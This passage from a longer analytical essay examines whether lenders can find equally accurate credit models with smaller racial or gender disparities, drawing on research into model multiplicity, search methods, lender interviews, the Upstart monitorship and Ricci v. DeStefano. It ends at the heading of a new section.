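The argument for making companies search for less discriminatory algorithms depends on model multiplicity. If the mortgage lender has many equally accurate models to choose from, it may be able to reduce its disparity without losing accuracy. But two models can disagree about thousands of individuals and still have the same approval rate for each group, and therefore the same disparity.

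### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to a lender for loans, and 60 from A and 50 from B are creditworthy. The lender has two models.

| | Model 1: A | Model 1: B | Model 2: A | Model 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy people approved | 55 | 35 | 50 | 40 |
| False approvals | 15 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| False denials | 5 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
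| Selection rate | 70% | 40% | 60% | 50% |

Each model misjudges 40 of 200 people, so both are 80 per cent accurate. Each approves 110 people, 20 of whom are not creditworthy. The lender's business would look the same under either model, but the disparity is 30 points under Model 1 and 10 under Model 2.

Model 1's selection-rate ratio is 0.57, below the four-fifths threshold, and Model 2's is 0.83, above it. Model 1's gap is about 4.3 times the size that chance would typically produce, while Model 2's is 1.4 times.

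The difference comes from how each model distributes its mistakes. For any group,

selection rate = base rate + (false approvals − false denials) ÷ group size.

Model 1's mistakes raise group A's approval rate by 10 points and lower group B's by 10, which turns a 10-point difference in base rates into a 30-point difference in approval rates. Model 2's mistakes cancel out within each group, so the difference stays at 10 points. A third model could make 7 false approvals and 12 false denials in group A, and 13 false approvals and 8 false denials in group B. It would also make 40 mistakes, but it would approve 55 people in each group and so have no disparity.

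Models that make few mistakes can differ less in their disparities. Equalising the selection rates in this example takes at least 10 mistakes, because each mistake changes the number selected from one group by one. No model that is more than 95 per cent accurate can do it. Laufer and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the limit depends on the groups' sizes and base rates. They find that the limit matters only for extremely accurate models.

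### The set of good models

To define the set of good models, researchers start with a class of models, such as all logistic regressions on the lender's features, and find the best one, *h*₀. The set contains every model *h* in the class for which

*L*(*h*) ≤ *L*(*h*₀) + ε.

Here *L* is the loss, which measures how badly a model's predictions fit the data, and ε is the tolerance. Suppose the loss is the error rate and the best model is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 21 per cent of the time. Computer scientists often call this set the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people give conflicting accounts of a murder.

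Different models can come from several sources.

| What the lender changes | Why the model changes |
|---|---|
| Random seed | Training may start from different weights or take the records in a different order |
| Training data | Another sample of past borrowers contains different chance patterns |
| Features | Different facts about applicants can predict repayment equally well |
| Model class | A decision tree divides applicants up differently from a logistic regression |
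| Target | Predicting late payments ranks people differently from predicting defaults |
| Cut-off | A higher or lower threshold changes who gets a loan |

In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) consider only the choices developers make after fixing the target, the outcome the model predicts. If one model predicts late payments and another predicts defaults, equal accuracy does not show that they are equally useful, so the lender would need a separate argument for treating them as alternatives. Moving the cut-off also makes models harder to compare because it usually changes the number of loans.

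Some of these changes produce much more variety than others. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a hospital choosing 250 of 1,000 patients for a care programme. Training 997 neural networks on different samples of the data produced 997 different lists of patients. When only the order of the training data was shuffled, 959 models produced just 75 different lists. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) similarly finds that variety comes from combining changes to the data and the model's parameters rather than from training many models.

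The set of equally accurate models can grow even as accuracy improves, because more complex models can fit the data better but are also more sensitive to random choices during training. Black, Raghavan and Barocas prove that models must converge as they approach the best possible predictor, but models in use are usually far from it.

### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, introduced two measures of how much the models in such a set disagree. Both start from a baseline model, the one that the company would normally use. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one other model in the set gives a different answer. Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that could change if the company switched to a single other model. For *n* people,

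ambiguity = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxₕ 1[*h*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *h*₀(*x*ᵢ)]

discrepancy = maxₕ (1/*n*) Σᵢ 1[*h*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *h*₀(*x*ᵢ)].

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the two models disagree about person *i* and 0 when they agree. Ambiguity can use a different rival model for each person, while discrepancy uses the same rival for everyone, so discrepancy can never exceed ambiguity.

Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 people in four blocks of 25, defined by two yes-or-no features. The outcome occurs for people who have exactly one of the features. No linear model can classify all four blocks correctly, but there are four linear models that each misclassify only one block, a different one in each case. Any two of these models give different predictions for 50 people, so discrepancy is 50 per cent. Everyone's prediction depends on which model is chosen, so ambiguity is 100 per cent.

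Discrepancy has an upper limit because when two models disagree about a yes-or-no outcome, one of them must be wrong. If the baseline's error rate is *R*, and the other model's is at most *R* + ε, they can disagree about at most 2*R* + ε of the people. The four linear models reach this limit, which is 50 per cent because each is wrong 25 per cent of the time. The limit for the two lending models is 40 per cent, or 80 applicants, though they could produce the rates in the table while disagreeing about only 20.

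The researchers then measured ambiguity and discrepancy on eight datasets about reoffending and failure to appear in court, with a tolerance of one percentage point. Ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 per cent. For predictions of rearrest in records of criminal defendants collected by the news organisation ProPublica, ambiguity was 44 per cent and discrepancy was 17 per cent. The baseline models on these datasets were wrong about a third of the time, so models with similar accuracy could disagree in many cases.

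These figures came from a search designed to find the models that disagreed most. When Marx and colleagues instead trained 1,100 logistic regressions with different settings on the same ProPublica data, they found ambiguity of only 10 per cent and discrepancy of 7 per cent. A company that trains a few variants and finds little disagreement therefore can't rule out greater disagreement among other equally accurate models.

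### When a random seed decides who gets a loan

Suppose the lender trains its model twice with different random seeds. The two versions are equally accurate, but one approves a particular applicant and the other rejects her. Black, Raghavan and Barocas argue that accuracy alone can no longer justify the rejection. It seemed to justify such decisions only because people assumed there was a single most accurate model.

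A study of 500,000 credit files found that 29 per cent of consumers had scores at least 50 points apart at the three American credit bureaus. Multiplicity could explain much of these differences if the bureaus had similar information, but any discrepancies between their files would also have contributed.

The applicant's complaint has limits. If the lender makes 110 loans either way, the version that approves her must reject someone the other version approves, and both versions are equally accurate. She therefore has no better claim to the version that approves her than that person has to the other, but this does not give the lender a reason to reject her.

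Black, Raghavan and Barocas distinguish arbitrary choices, which nobody thought about, from random choices, which somebody deliberately left to chance. They propose that a lender write down what it wants besides accuracy, such as similar error rates across groups, and keep only the models that meet those criteria. The lender could then combine the remaining models' predictions by vote or pick one model at random. Voting suits a government agency that has to be consistent. Random selection may suit private lenders, because if they all used the same model, they would all reject the same people.

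The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman consider arbitrariness a problem only when people are shut out everywhere in this way. Jain, Creel and colleagues add that a model from the set of good models cannot be arbitrary if it serves the lender's purposes, though using it may still be unfair.

A lender has good reason to choose the model with the smallest disparity from a set of equally accurate models, but several may be nearly tied. Marx and colleagues looked for the smallest racial difference in accuracy among the good models for the ProPublica data and found 102 models within one percentage point of it.

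The uncertainty can also affect groups unequally. In ProPublica's data on violent crime, ambiguity was 72.9 per cent for African American defendants and 37.2 per cent for white defendants, so the developer's choice of model mattered for a far larger share of African Americans. This does not mean that the baseline model was harsher to them, because a different model could have changed their predictions in either direction.

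When a person makes the final decision, a difference between two models may not affect the outcome. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely tested whether it does.

### Why disagreement may not reduce the disparity

Suppose the lender replaces Model 2 with a model that rejects ten group A applicants whom Model 2 approved and approves ten others from group A whom Model 2 rejected. Twenty applicants get different answers, but both groups' selection rates stay the same. Black, Raghavan and Barocas note that differences in individual decisions often cancel out like this at the group level. With 100 people in each group, 20 different answers can shift the disparity by anywhere from 0 to 20 percentage points. High discrepancy therefore makes a large change in disparity possible but does not guarantee one.

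Two models can even make identical decisions while working differently. Black, Raghavan and Barocas describe two credit-scoring models that made the same decision about every applicant, although one model's decisions were explained by gender and the other's by income and tax payments. Replacing the gender-based model with the other would make the lender's process look better without changing any applicant's result.

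The good models that a company finds may also have very similar disparities. Jain and colleagues calculated the ratio of the average number of chronic illnesses among selected Black patients to the average among selected white patients. A ratio above 1 suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place in the programme. When about a third of patients qualified, the lowest average ratios from four ways of generating models were between 1.12 and 1.19. Yet the hospital could have selected just as many qualified patients with a ratio of about 0.9. Depending on the method, 15 to 30 per cent of qualified patients did not get a place under any of the models.

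This is good evidence that hundreds of models can share a bias, but weaker evidence that the hospital could have avoided it. Jain and colleagues built their comparison using illnesses that patients developed later, which no hospital would have known about when it made its choice. Their ratio also measures something different from a gap in selection rates.

Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about how much disparities vary. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, they found that a model chosen at random from a set of sufficiently accurate models is much less fair than the fairest one in the set, so a developer who considers only accuracy is unlikely to end up with the fairest. But their set includes every pattern of approvals and denials that is accurate enough, and they acknowledge that training may never produce some of these patterns.

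In the lending example, there are about 2 × 10⁴² ways to be wrong about exactly 40 of the 200 applicants. The average disparity across all of them is 6 points, because random mistakes pull selection rates towards 50 per cent. A trained model can't distribute its mistakes so freely, because it gives people with the same features the same answer. If it underrates one kind of applicant, it will underrate nearly all applicants of that kind. We can therefore infer little from the number of possible patterns about which models the lender could train.

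Dai and colleagues also show that, with enough data, the average model in the set makes as many mistakes as the tolerance allows, because the number of patterns grows rapidly with the number of mistakes. Among the 200 applicants, there are about four times as many patterns with 40 mistakes as with 39. A lender that tolerates one extra mistake per 100 applicants and picks a model at random from the set should therefore expect nearly that many.

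Bias in the target or the data is harder to avoid by choosing another model, since the good models may all share it. Suppose two groups of 100 people each have 60 creditworthy members, but the lender's records wrongly show ten of those in group B as defaulters. A perfect model would approve 60 people from each group and have no disparity, but it would be 95 per cent accurate when judged against the records. If the best model reached 98 per cent on the same records, and good models had to be within one point of it, the perfect model would be excluded.

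Laufer and colleagues deliberately assume a fixed dataset and target. An applicant who thinks either is biased would do better to challenge the lender's claim of business necessity than to look for another model that fits the same records.

### Does a less discriminatory model almost always exist?

Black and colleagues reason that a less discriminatory algorithm "almost always exists" because another good model must have a smaller disparity than the company's, unless the company happens to have chosen the one with the smallest.

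It is almost true by definition that a less discriminatory model nearly always exists, but the improvement may be small. If every good model had a disparity between 14.9 and 15 points, switching to a less discriminatory one would hardly help a rejected applicant. Black and colleagues concede that large reductions are not guaranteed, particularly when a model has a large disparity but makes few mistakes. They reply that models in areas covered by civil rights law often make many mistakes, which should leave room for a meaningful reduction.

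Laufer and colleagues prove that, for a fixed group of people whose outcomes are known, decision rules with lower disparity exist in most reasonable settings. A company therefore can't usually argue that its disparity is mathematically unavoidable. But Laufer and colleagues warn that models with lower disparity are not always available or easy to find.

They also prove that finding the least discriminatory rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. A computer can efficiently get as close to the best rule as desired, but only if it is given every type of applicant and how likely each is to repay. A real lender has to estimate these probabilities from limited records.

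*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) reports that critics of the duty to search doubt it would reduce disparities meaningfully. Multiplicity alone does not prove them wrong. If a model makes many mistakes and its target and records are sound, a smaller disparity at the same accuracy is usually possible in principle. But the lender can find out only by experiment whether it can train such a model and whether the improvement will last with new applicants.

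## How much a search among equally accurate models finds

The mortgage lender can calculate the smallest possible disparity at each level of performance before it trains another model. Laufer and colleagues derived this limit exactly, and it constrains only extremely accurate models. In experiments with trained models, the reductions in disparity are much smaller than the limit allows, and some shrink or vanish on new applicants.

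### The limit on any decision rule

Laufer and colleagues measure a decision rule's performance by its utility,

*U* = TPR − λ × FPR.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of creditworthy applicants the rule approves. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of would-be defaulters it approves. λ sets how heavily these mistaken approvals count. A perfect rule has a utility of 1.

Call the group with the higher base rate group 1. Some rule with no disparity at all performs at least as well as the lender's model if, and only if, the model's utility is no higher than

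*U*\* = 1 − min[*n*₁/*n*₊, λ*n*₂/*n*₋] × (BR₁ − BR₂).

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups, *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the total numbers of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the base rates.

Suppose group 1 has 600 applicants, 300 of them creditworthy, and group 2 has 400, 120 of them creditworthy. The base rates are 0.5 and 0.3, and overall 420 applicants are creditworthy and 580 are not. With λ = 1,

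*U*\* = 1 − min[600/420, 400/580] × 0.2 ≈ 1 − 0.69 × 0.2 ≈ 0.86.

The formula comes from starting with a perfect rule and reducing its disparity with the least loss of utility. A perfect rule approves half of group 1 and 30 per cent of group 2, so its disparity is 20 points. The lender could close that gap by rejecting 120 creditworthy people in group 1, which would cut the true positive rate to 300/420 and the utility to 0.71. Or it could approve 80 people in group 2 who will default, which would raise the false positive rate to 80/580 but cut the utility only to 0.86, a smaller loss.

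Each of those 80 approvals costs the same utility and closes the gap by the same amount. The best available combinations of utility and disparity therefore lie on a straight line from the perfect rule to the best rule with no disparity. For a utility above 0.86, the smallest possible disparity is

0.20 − (1 − *U*)/0.69.

At a utility of 0.93 this gives about 0.10, which the lender would reach by making about 41 of the 80 extra approvals.

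A model that approves 80 per cent of creditworthy applicants and 30 per cent of the others has a utility of 0.5, far below the threshold. A lender can't defend such a model's disparity by pointing to the groups' different base rates.

But the rule in the proof can pick out exactly 80 people because it uses the outcomes of their loans, while the lender has only their files. The theorem shows that a better rule exists, but it doesn't give the lender a way to learn that rule from past loans.

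All 80 extra loans in the example go to people who will default, and a default may leave a borrower worse off than a rejection. If defaults cost enough that the lender set λ at 3, the cheapest way to remove the disparity would be to reject the 120 creditworthy people in group 1, which would do nothing for group 2. A court that looked only at selection rates would count either change as an improvement.

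### Why the best rule is hard to compute

Suppose the lender groups applicants with identical files into types and knows how likely each type is to repay. Approving a type changes the utility and raises or lowers the disparity, each by a fixed amount. To find the least discriminatory rule, the lender must choose the set of types whose effects on the disparity come closest to cancelling out, without letting the utility fall. With only 40 types, there are about a trillion possible sets.

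Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any less discriminatory rule exists is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Their proof uses an older problem called subset sum, which involves finding numbers in a list that add up to zero. In the list 3, −5, 2, 7, those numbers are 3, −5 and 2.

The proof turns the list of numbers in a subset sum puzzle into a population of loan applicants. Each positive number becomes a type of applicant from group 1, each negative number becomes a type from group 2, and numbers further from zero become types with more people. It then adds a few more people so that the groups are the same size and the lender's current rule has a disparity so small that any better rule must have none. The types that a better rule approves therefore correspond to numbers that add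 up to zero. Anyone who could always find such a rule quickly could also solve every subset sum puzzle quickly.

This result gives companies a weaker excuse than it might seem to. It depends on an exact cancellation in the invented population, but a court would only be interested in a reduction large enough to matter. Laufer and colleagues show that a much faster method can find an alternative whenever the current disparity exceeds the smallest possible one by more than a chosen factor. If the lender's disparity is 15 points and the factor is 1.05, the method is certain to find an improvement if some rule with the same utility has a disparity below about 14.3 points. Many hard problems cannot be approximated this closely.

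The fast method still needs the true repayment probability for every type of applicant, which no lender has. Other researchers have developed ways to train low-disparity models on ordinary samples, but these methods don't have the same guarantee for every kind of model.

### Retraining at random

The simplest practical search is to train the same kind of model many times and keep the version with the smallest disparity. Laufer and colleagues tried this on two public datasets. With the Adult census data, they used marital status, education, working hours and type of employer to predict who earned more than $50,000. With German Credit, which has only 1,000 records, they predicted creditworthiness. In both cases, they measured the disparity between men and women.

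For each combination of dataset and model type, the researchers trained 10,000 models, changing either the random seed or the sample of training records. They then drew up to 100 of these models at a time, picked the one with the lowest disparity on one set of held-out data, and measured that model's disparity on another set. They repeated the draw 2,000 times. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the 100 candidates.

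| Data | Model type | What varied | Change in disparity (points) | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Decision tree | Training sample | −4.53 | −0.011 |
| Adult | Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.70 | −0.019 |
| Adult | Random forest | Random seed | −0.58 | +0.013 |
| Adult | Random forest | Training sample | −0.96 | +0.012 |
| German Credit | Decision tree | Training sample | −0.19 | −0.001 |
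| German Credit | Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.36 | −0.006 |
| German Credit | Random forest | Random seed | +0.15 | −0.003 |
| German Credit | Random forest | Training sample | −0.61 | +0.003 |

All four reductions in disparity on Adult were statistically significant, and so were the changes in utility for logistic regression and random forests. Utility improved for random forests but fell for logistic regression, which is unsurprising because the researchers chose models on disparity alone.

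These gains are small compared with the gap in the data. In Adult, about 31 per cent of the men and 11 per cent of the women earned more than $50,000, so even a perfect model would have a disparity of about 20 points. The random forest started with the widest disparity of the three model types and improved by less than a point. On German Credit, where Laufer and colleagues call the starting disparity "minuscule", no gain was significant.

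The experiment also shows that a company searching in good faith will often reject a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory. When the researchers chose among 100 decision trees on Adult, the tree they picked was also the least discriminatory on the final test data 73 per cent of the time. For random forests, this happened only 30 to 37 per cent of the time. On German Credit, it happened in less than 2 per cent of draws, about as often as with a random pick. Laufer and colleagues conclude that it may be a mistake to make liability depend on whether a company considered and rejected an alternative, as *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* proposes.

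### Knowing when to stop

Richard Pace, a consultant who advises lenders, complained in 2022 that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". Hays and colleagues propose a limit for lenders that retrain at random. The lender decides what a model costs to train and how much it would pay for each point of reduction in the disparity. It should keep training models as long as the expected reduction from one more is worth more to it than the cost of training that model.

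The expected gain from training another model falls quickly. If a lender trains *t* + 1 models independently by the same procedure, each is equally likely to have the smallest disparity, so the chance that the last one beats all the others is 1/(*t* + 1), ignoring ties. After 99 models, the next has a 1 per cent chance of beating them all. To have an even chance of improving on its best model so far, the lender has to double the number of models it has trained.

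The same reasoning applies to FairPlay, which found no suitable alternatives in 100 searches but found some in 300. If the searches were independent draws, the best of 300 would be among the last 200 two times out of three, so finding a better model later is weak evidence that a lender stopped too soon, and the size of the improvement matters more.

A lender that wants to prove it has searched enough needs more than the average chance of finding a better model, since its first 99 models may all have been unlucky draws. Hays and colleagues derive an upper limit on the chance that the next model sets a new record. The limit holds at every step of the search with a chosen level of confidence. At 95 per cent confidence, it is about 7.4 per cent after 100 models. They multiply this by the largest possible improvement to limit the expected gain. If the best disparity so far is 10 points, the next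 model can't improve it by more than 10, so the expected gain is at most 0.74 points. If the best disparity is still 10 points after 1,000 models, the expected gain is at most about 0.1 points.

This limit is so conservative that a lender can spend more proving it has searched enough than any improvement could be worth. Suppose a lender values each point of reduced disparity at $10,000 and pays $10 to train a model. If the lowest disparity it has found is 10 points, removing the disparity altogether would be worth $100,000. After training 10,000 models, the lender has spent that much, yet the formula still allows for an expected gain of up to about $122 from the next one. Because that is more than the $10 training cost, the lender should continue under the formula. The lender can halve the limit by assuming that better models are rarer than worse ones, but it then has to defend that assumption.

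Hays and colleagues tested their stopping rule on the Adult dataset, employment records from Alabama and mortgage applications from New York, measuring disparities between white people and everyone else. They trained about 4 million models on samples of 3,000 records, and estimate that this would cost about $165 on rented computers. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. In several settings, the gains were tiny after fewer than ten models. The rule typically continued the search for tens of models longer than necessary, and longer still on the mortgage data.

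The researchers aimed for the guarantee to fail in at most 5 per cent of runs, but for random forests on the employment data the true expected gain exceeded the limit at some point in 38 per cent. They blame the way they simulated the data, which broke one of the assumptions behind the guarantee, and expect it to hold better in real use. A court should want that expectation tested before it accepts such a certificate.

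Even a valid certificate covers only one way of searching. It can show that training more logistic regressions on the same features would add little, but a different set of features might still help a great deal. It also doesn't cover a search in which developers use what they learn from each model to adjust the next.

### Directed search

Random retraining does nothing to steer the lender towards models with less disparity. Dai and colleagues' finding that a typical good model is much less fair than the fairest one suggests that a more deliberate search could do better. Developers can add disparity to the loss that training minimises:

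loss = prediction error + μ × disparity.

The number μ sets how much accuracy can be given up to reduce the disparity. If debts and district predicted repayment almost equally well, this extra term would shift weight towards whichever separated the groups less. Most such methods use data on race or sex during training, and many lenders fear that this is itself unlawful.

Hays and colleagues also trained models with Fairlearn, free software that constrains disparity during training. The next table shows their results for the New York mortgage data. The figures in the best-of-60 column are rough estimates based on the average and spread of the disparities they report, assuming the disparities follow a bell curve.

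| Model type | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, best of 60 | Fairlearn, average | Change in average accuracy with Fairlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 30.0 points | about 25 points | 24.1 points | −0.1 points |
| Random forest | 19.2 points | about 7 points | 16.4 points | +0.3 points |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 19.4 points | about 16 points | 17.7 points | none |

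Fairlearn reduced the average disparity in all three cases with almost no loss of accuracy. Retraining 60 times appears to do about as well or better, but the estimates overstate its benefit. Part of the spread comes from the researchers' use of 45 different samples, and a lender would have only one. The random forests with the lowest disparity were also about 5 points less accurate, so many lenders would not accept them as alternatives. A lender could combine the methods by training many models with Fairlearn and choosing among them.

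Fairlearn made little difference on the Adult dataset because the researchers had set it to keep the disparity below 20 points, and ordinary models were already well below that.

### Searching every linear model

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, replace sampling with a search that can consider every linear model. Linear models, such as logistic regression, add up weighted features and compare the total with a cut-off. The method can also prove that no better linear model exists for a given set of records.

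Gillis and colleagues write the search as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Each applicant has a variable that equals 1 if the model gets that person wrong and 0 if it doesn't. The computer looks for the feature weights that make the disparity as small as possible without rejecting a larger share of creditworthy applicants than the lender's model does, or approving a larger share of those who default. This is stricter than requiring equal accuracy, which would let the new model make more errors of one kind if it made fewer of the other. The difference matters because a default usually costs a lender more than a missed customer. The paper uses the rule of thumb that three good accounts make up for one default.

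To avoid checking every possible model, the solver splits the problem into branches, such as models that misjudge a particular applicant and models that don't. It calculates how low the disparity could go in each branch and discards any branch that can't beat the best model found so far. Once no branches remain, that model is provably the least discriminatory linear model for those records. If time runs out first, the solver still reports a disparity level that no linear model could go below.

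Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits across three datasets, two types of starting model and three lending scenarios. They measured disparity as the difference between groups in the share of creditworthy applicants the model rejected. The method found a less discriminatory model in every audit, and in 14 of them it proved within an hour that the model was the best possible.

They then checked the models on separate test data. The results below are for logistic regression in the standard scenario. The FICO data compare people with thin credit files to everyone else. A thin file is not a protected trait, but some internal audits use it as a stand-in for one because it affects protected groups unequally.

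| | Audit data: lender's model | Audit data: alternative | Test data: lender's model | Test data: alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO: disparity | 13.9 points | 3.3 points | 10.2 points | 2.3 points |
| FICO: creditworthy applicants rejected | 52.3% | 50.9% | 51.2% | 52.1% |
| FICO: defaulters approved | 9.6% | 8.6% | 11.6% | 12.6% |
| German Credit: disparity | 12.3 points | 0 points | 6.9 points | 4.7 points |
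| German Credit: creditworthy applicants rejected | 36.2% | 0% | 42.4% | 20.9% |
| German Credit: defaulters approved | 30.5% | 28.8% | 34.4% | 62.3% |

The FICO result is encouraging because most of the reduction remained and both error rates rose by only about one point. The German Credit result calls for caution. On the audit data, the alternative seemed to approve every creditworthy applicant without approving more defaulters, but on new applicants it approved nearly twice as many defaulters as the lender's model. The audit set contained only 200 people and the model could use 56 features, so the solver could easily fit chance patterns.

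Gillis and colleagues report that the reductions in disparity carried over to the test data in 15 of the 18 audits. But in all 12 audits on FICO and German Credit, the alternative approved a larger share of defaulters on the test data than the lender's model did. A lender could fairly object that these alternatives no longer met the business need. Gillis and colleagues regard a discovered model as a reason for the lender to redo its development, and don't suggest the lender simply adopt it.

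Their proofs that no better model exists cover only linear models that use the existing features and records. A lender that obtains such a proof might still find a better model by using a decision tree, adding new information about savings or predicting a different target.

### What lenders do

Few lenders search this thoroughly. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how American lenders test their models. Most described "drop-one" analysis, in which developers remove one feature at a time, retrain the model and see whether the disparity falls. A former regulator said companies generally go no further than this or similar changes to the features.

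Drop-one analysis suits a model with a few features and one obvious proxy, but it handles redundant encoding badly. If a model can predict race from 101 weak proxies, removing any one of them leaves the other 100. For a model with 50 features, drop-one analysis also produces only 50 alternatives, each very similar to the original.

A few interviewees described much larger searches, in which their companies train thousands of candidate models with different designs and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1 or 2 per cent of the best. One engineer had used adversarial training and found it far more effective than dropping features. This method trains a second model to predict each applicant's protected trait from the first model's predictions, and penalises the first model when the second is accurate.

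Other companies won't accept any loss of performance, so their searches have little chance of success. One specialist recalled modellers who insisted that a change of 0.000001 in the AUC was meaningful. Another described a model that scored 0.5 on a standard measure of how well it separated defaulters from other borrowers. The modellers rejected alternatives that scored 0.48 and 0.49, though the specialist pointed out that lenders often let a model's performance slip by 2.5 or 5 per cent before they retrain it.

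A zero-loss rule is especially hard to defend when the lender applies it to candidates it already has. If the lender chose its model because that model scored highest on the held-out data, every other candidate scored lower on those data, perhaps only by chance. By applying the rule, the lender rules out all of them before looking at their disparities.

Separating the teams that build and test models causes further problems. Many lenders keep data on race away from the people who build models, and some also hide the results of the disparity tests. One engineer said builders would be told to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Testers often lack reliable data too. Outside mortgages, lenders mostly estimate race from surnames and addresses, which adds error to every comparison between models.

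Black and colleagues interviewed people from dozens of organisations but none from smaller lenders, and they did so before the repeal of the effects test in Regulation B. Their study is better evidence of the range of practices than of how common each one is. It still suggests that when a lender reports finding no alternative, a court should ask how the lender searched and how much performance it was willing to give up.

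### The Upstart monitorship

The law firm Relman Colfax, Upstart's independent monitor, conducted the best-documented search of a model in commercial use and published four reports. The search ended in an impasse over how much performance Upstart should have to give up.

The monitor's search is stronger evidence than the public datasets in one respect, because it used a real lender's model and records. It supports the claim that a determined outsider can find alternatives the company has not adopted. It is weak evidence that such searches reduce disparities for borrowers, since the company did not accept the monitor's standard and had replaced the model before the monitor finished the search.

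Upstart now promotes its own search method, adversarial training, in *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* as a way to make lending fairer while keeping risk assessment accurate. The company's willingness to use the method suggests that a directed search is practical at commercial scale. But we can't determine from a company's description of its own product how much disparity the method removes, or what Upstart counts as accurate enough.

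### The sceptics' case

The hope of reducing discrimination without losing accuracy predates the current debate about a duty to search. In 2021 Islam, Pan and Foulds published "Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?", and Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani reported negligible trade-offs between fairness and accuracy in public policy. Hays and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that a company can sometimes reduce discrimination without losing accuracy.

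Pace replied in a series of posts called "Fool's Gold", questioning whether the trade-off was so small and whether the alternative credit models really improved fairness. The test results from German Credit show why a lender might worry. The alternative appeared to lose no accuracy on the data used to find it, but it lost a lot on new applicants.

Another reason for doubt is that commercial lenders often train credit models on hundreds of thousands or millions of records, many more than these experiments used. Hays and colleagues expect models trained on that much data to differ less from one another, so retraining would gain less. This is a good objection to relying on random seeds, but a weaker one to changing the features or adding disparity to the loss, because those changes alter what the model learns however many records it has.

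A lender also has to consider several protected groups at once. One engineer told Black and colleagues that the work involved a "2 by 7 matrix" of demographic groups, and they report that it is hard to reduce the disparities for all of them. If half of all equally accurate models reduced the disparity for any given group, independently of the other groups, only one model in 64 would reduce it for all of six groups. A lender that trained 60 models would then expect to find about one.

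*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, reports that loans to Black borrowers earned the lender less than loans to other groups, and that loans to men earned less than loans to women. If a lender charges a group more than its risk justifies, loans to that group should earn more. The lower returns suggest that the model underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers, so a more accurate model would probably have charged them more and widened the disparity in prices.

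That audit concerns prices at one company, and it does not rule out an equally accurate model with less disparity. But it does undermine the assumption that a disparity usually comes from careless modelling that a lender would benefit from correcting. The experiments support the narrower expectation that a lender that has compared its models only on accuracy has a good chance of finding some reduction in disparity, especially if its current disparity is large and it is willing to change more than the random seed.

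## Whether searching with group data is itself disparate treatment

To compare the racial disparities of two models, a lender must know or estimate the race of the people in its records. Suppose the mortgage lender switches to the alternative from the earlier example, which approves 20 fewer white applicants and 20 more Black applicants. At least 20 white applicants then lose loans that the old model would have approved. One of them could sue for disparate treatment, arguing that the lender chose the new model because of race. If the lender keeps the old model, a rejected Black applicant can point to the other as a less discriminatory alternative.

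### Ricci v. DeStefano

The leading case on this conflict is the Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consultancy $100,000 to design the exams. To study the jobs, the consultancy's staff interviewed officers and rode along with them on duty, deliberately over-sampling minority firefighters. White candidates still passed far more often than minority candidates.

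| Examination | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58.1%) | 6 of 19 (31.6%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |

These gaps are well beyond what the four-fifths rule allows. Because the city could promote only top scorers, it could not have considered a Black candidate for any of the 15 vacancies. It threw out the results, saying it feared a disparate impact claim. White and Hispanic firefighters who had scored well then sued.

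The firefighters won by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, reasoned that the city had rejected the results because the higher scorers were white, however good its aims. The firefighters argued that fear of disparate impact liability could never excuse this, or could do so only if the tests really were unlawful. The city thought good faith should be enough. Kennedy took a middle standard from constitutional cases. Under it, an employer may take race-based action to avoid disparate impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would otherwise be liable.

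The pass rates did not meet that standard, because the city would have been liable only if the tests were unrelated to the job or it had refused an equally valid alternative. The city's lawyers pointed out that weighting the written and oral parts 30/70 instead of 60/40 would have let it consider three Black candidates. Kennedy replied that nobody had shown that the new weights were equally valid, and that changing them might have violated Title VII's separate ban on adjusting test scores by race.

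That reply is a problem for anyone searching for a less discriminatory algorithm, because such an algorithm may well use the same features with different weights. But New Haven already knew who had passed. Kennedy stressed that candidates had studied for months under announced rules, and he wrote that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. A lender that withdrew approvals after rescoring old applications would resemble New Haven, while one that used a new model only for future applicants would be closer to an employer still designing its test.

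Justice Antonin Scalia joined the opinion but doubted that designing a practice in advance makes it lawful. He wrote that an employer that avoided a quota but designed its hiring to produce the same numbers would still be discriminating intentionally, "just one step up the chain".

### Four ways to use race

A lender can use data on race at four points, and the legal risk generally rises as race gets closer to the individual decision.

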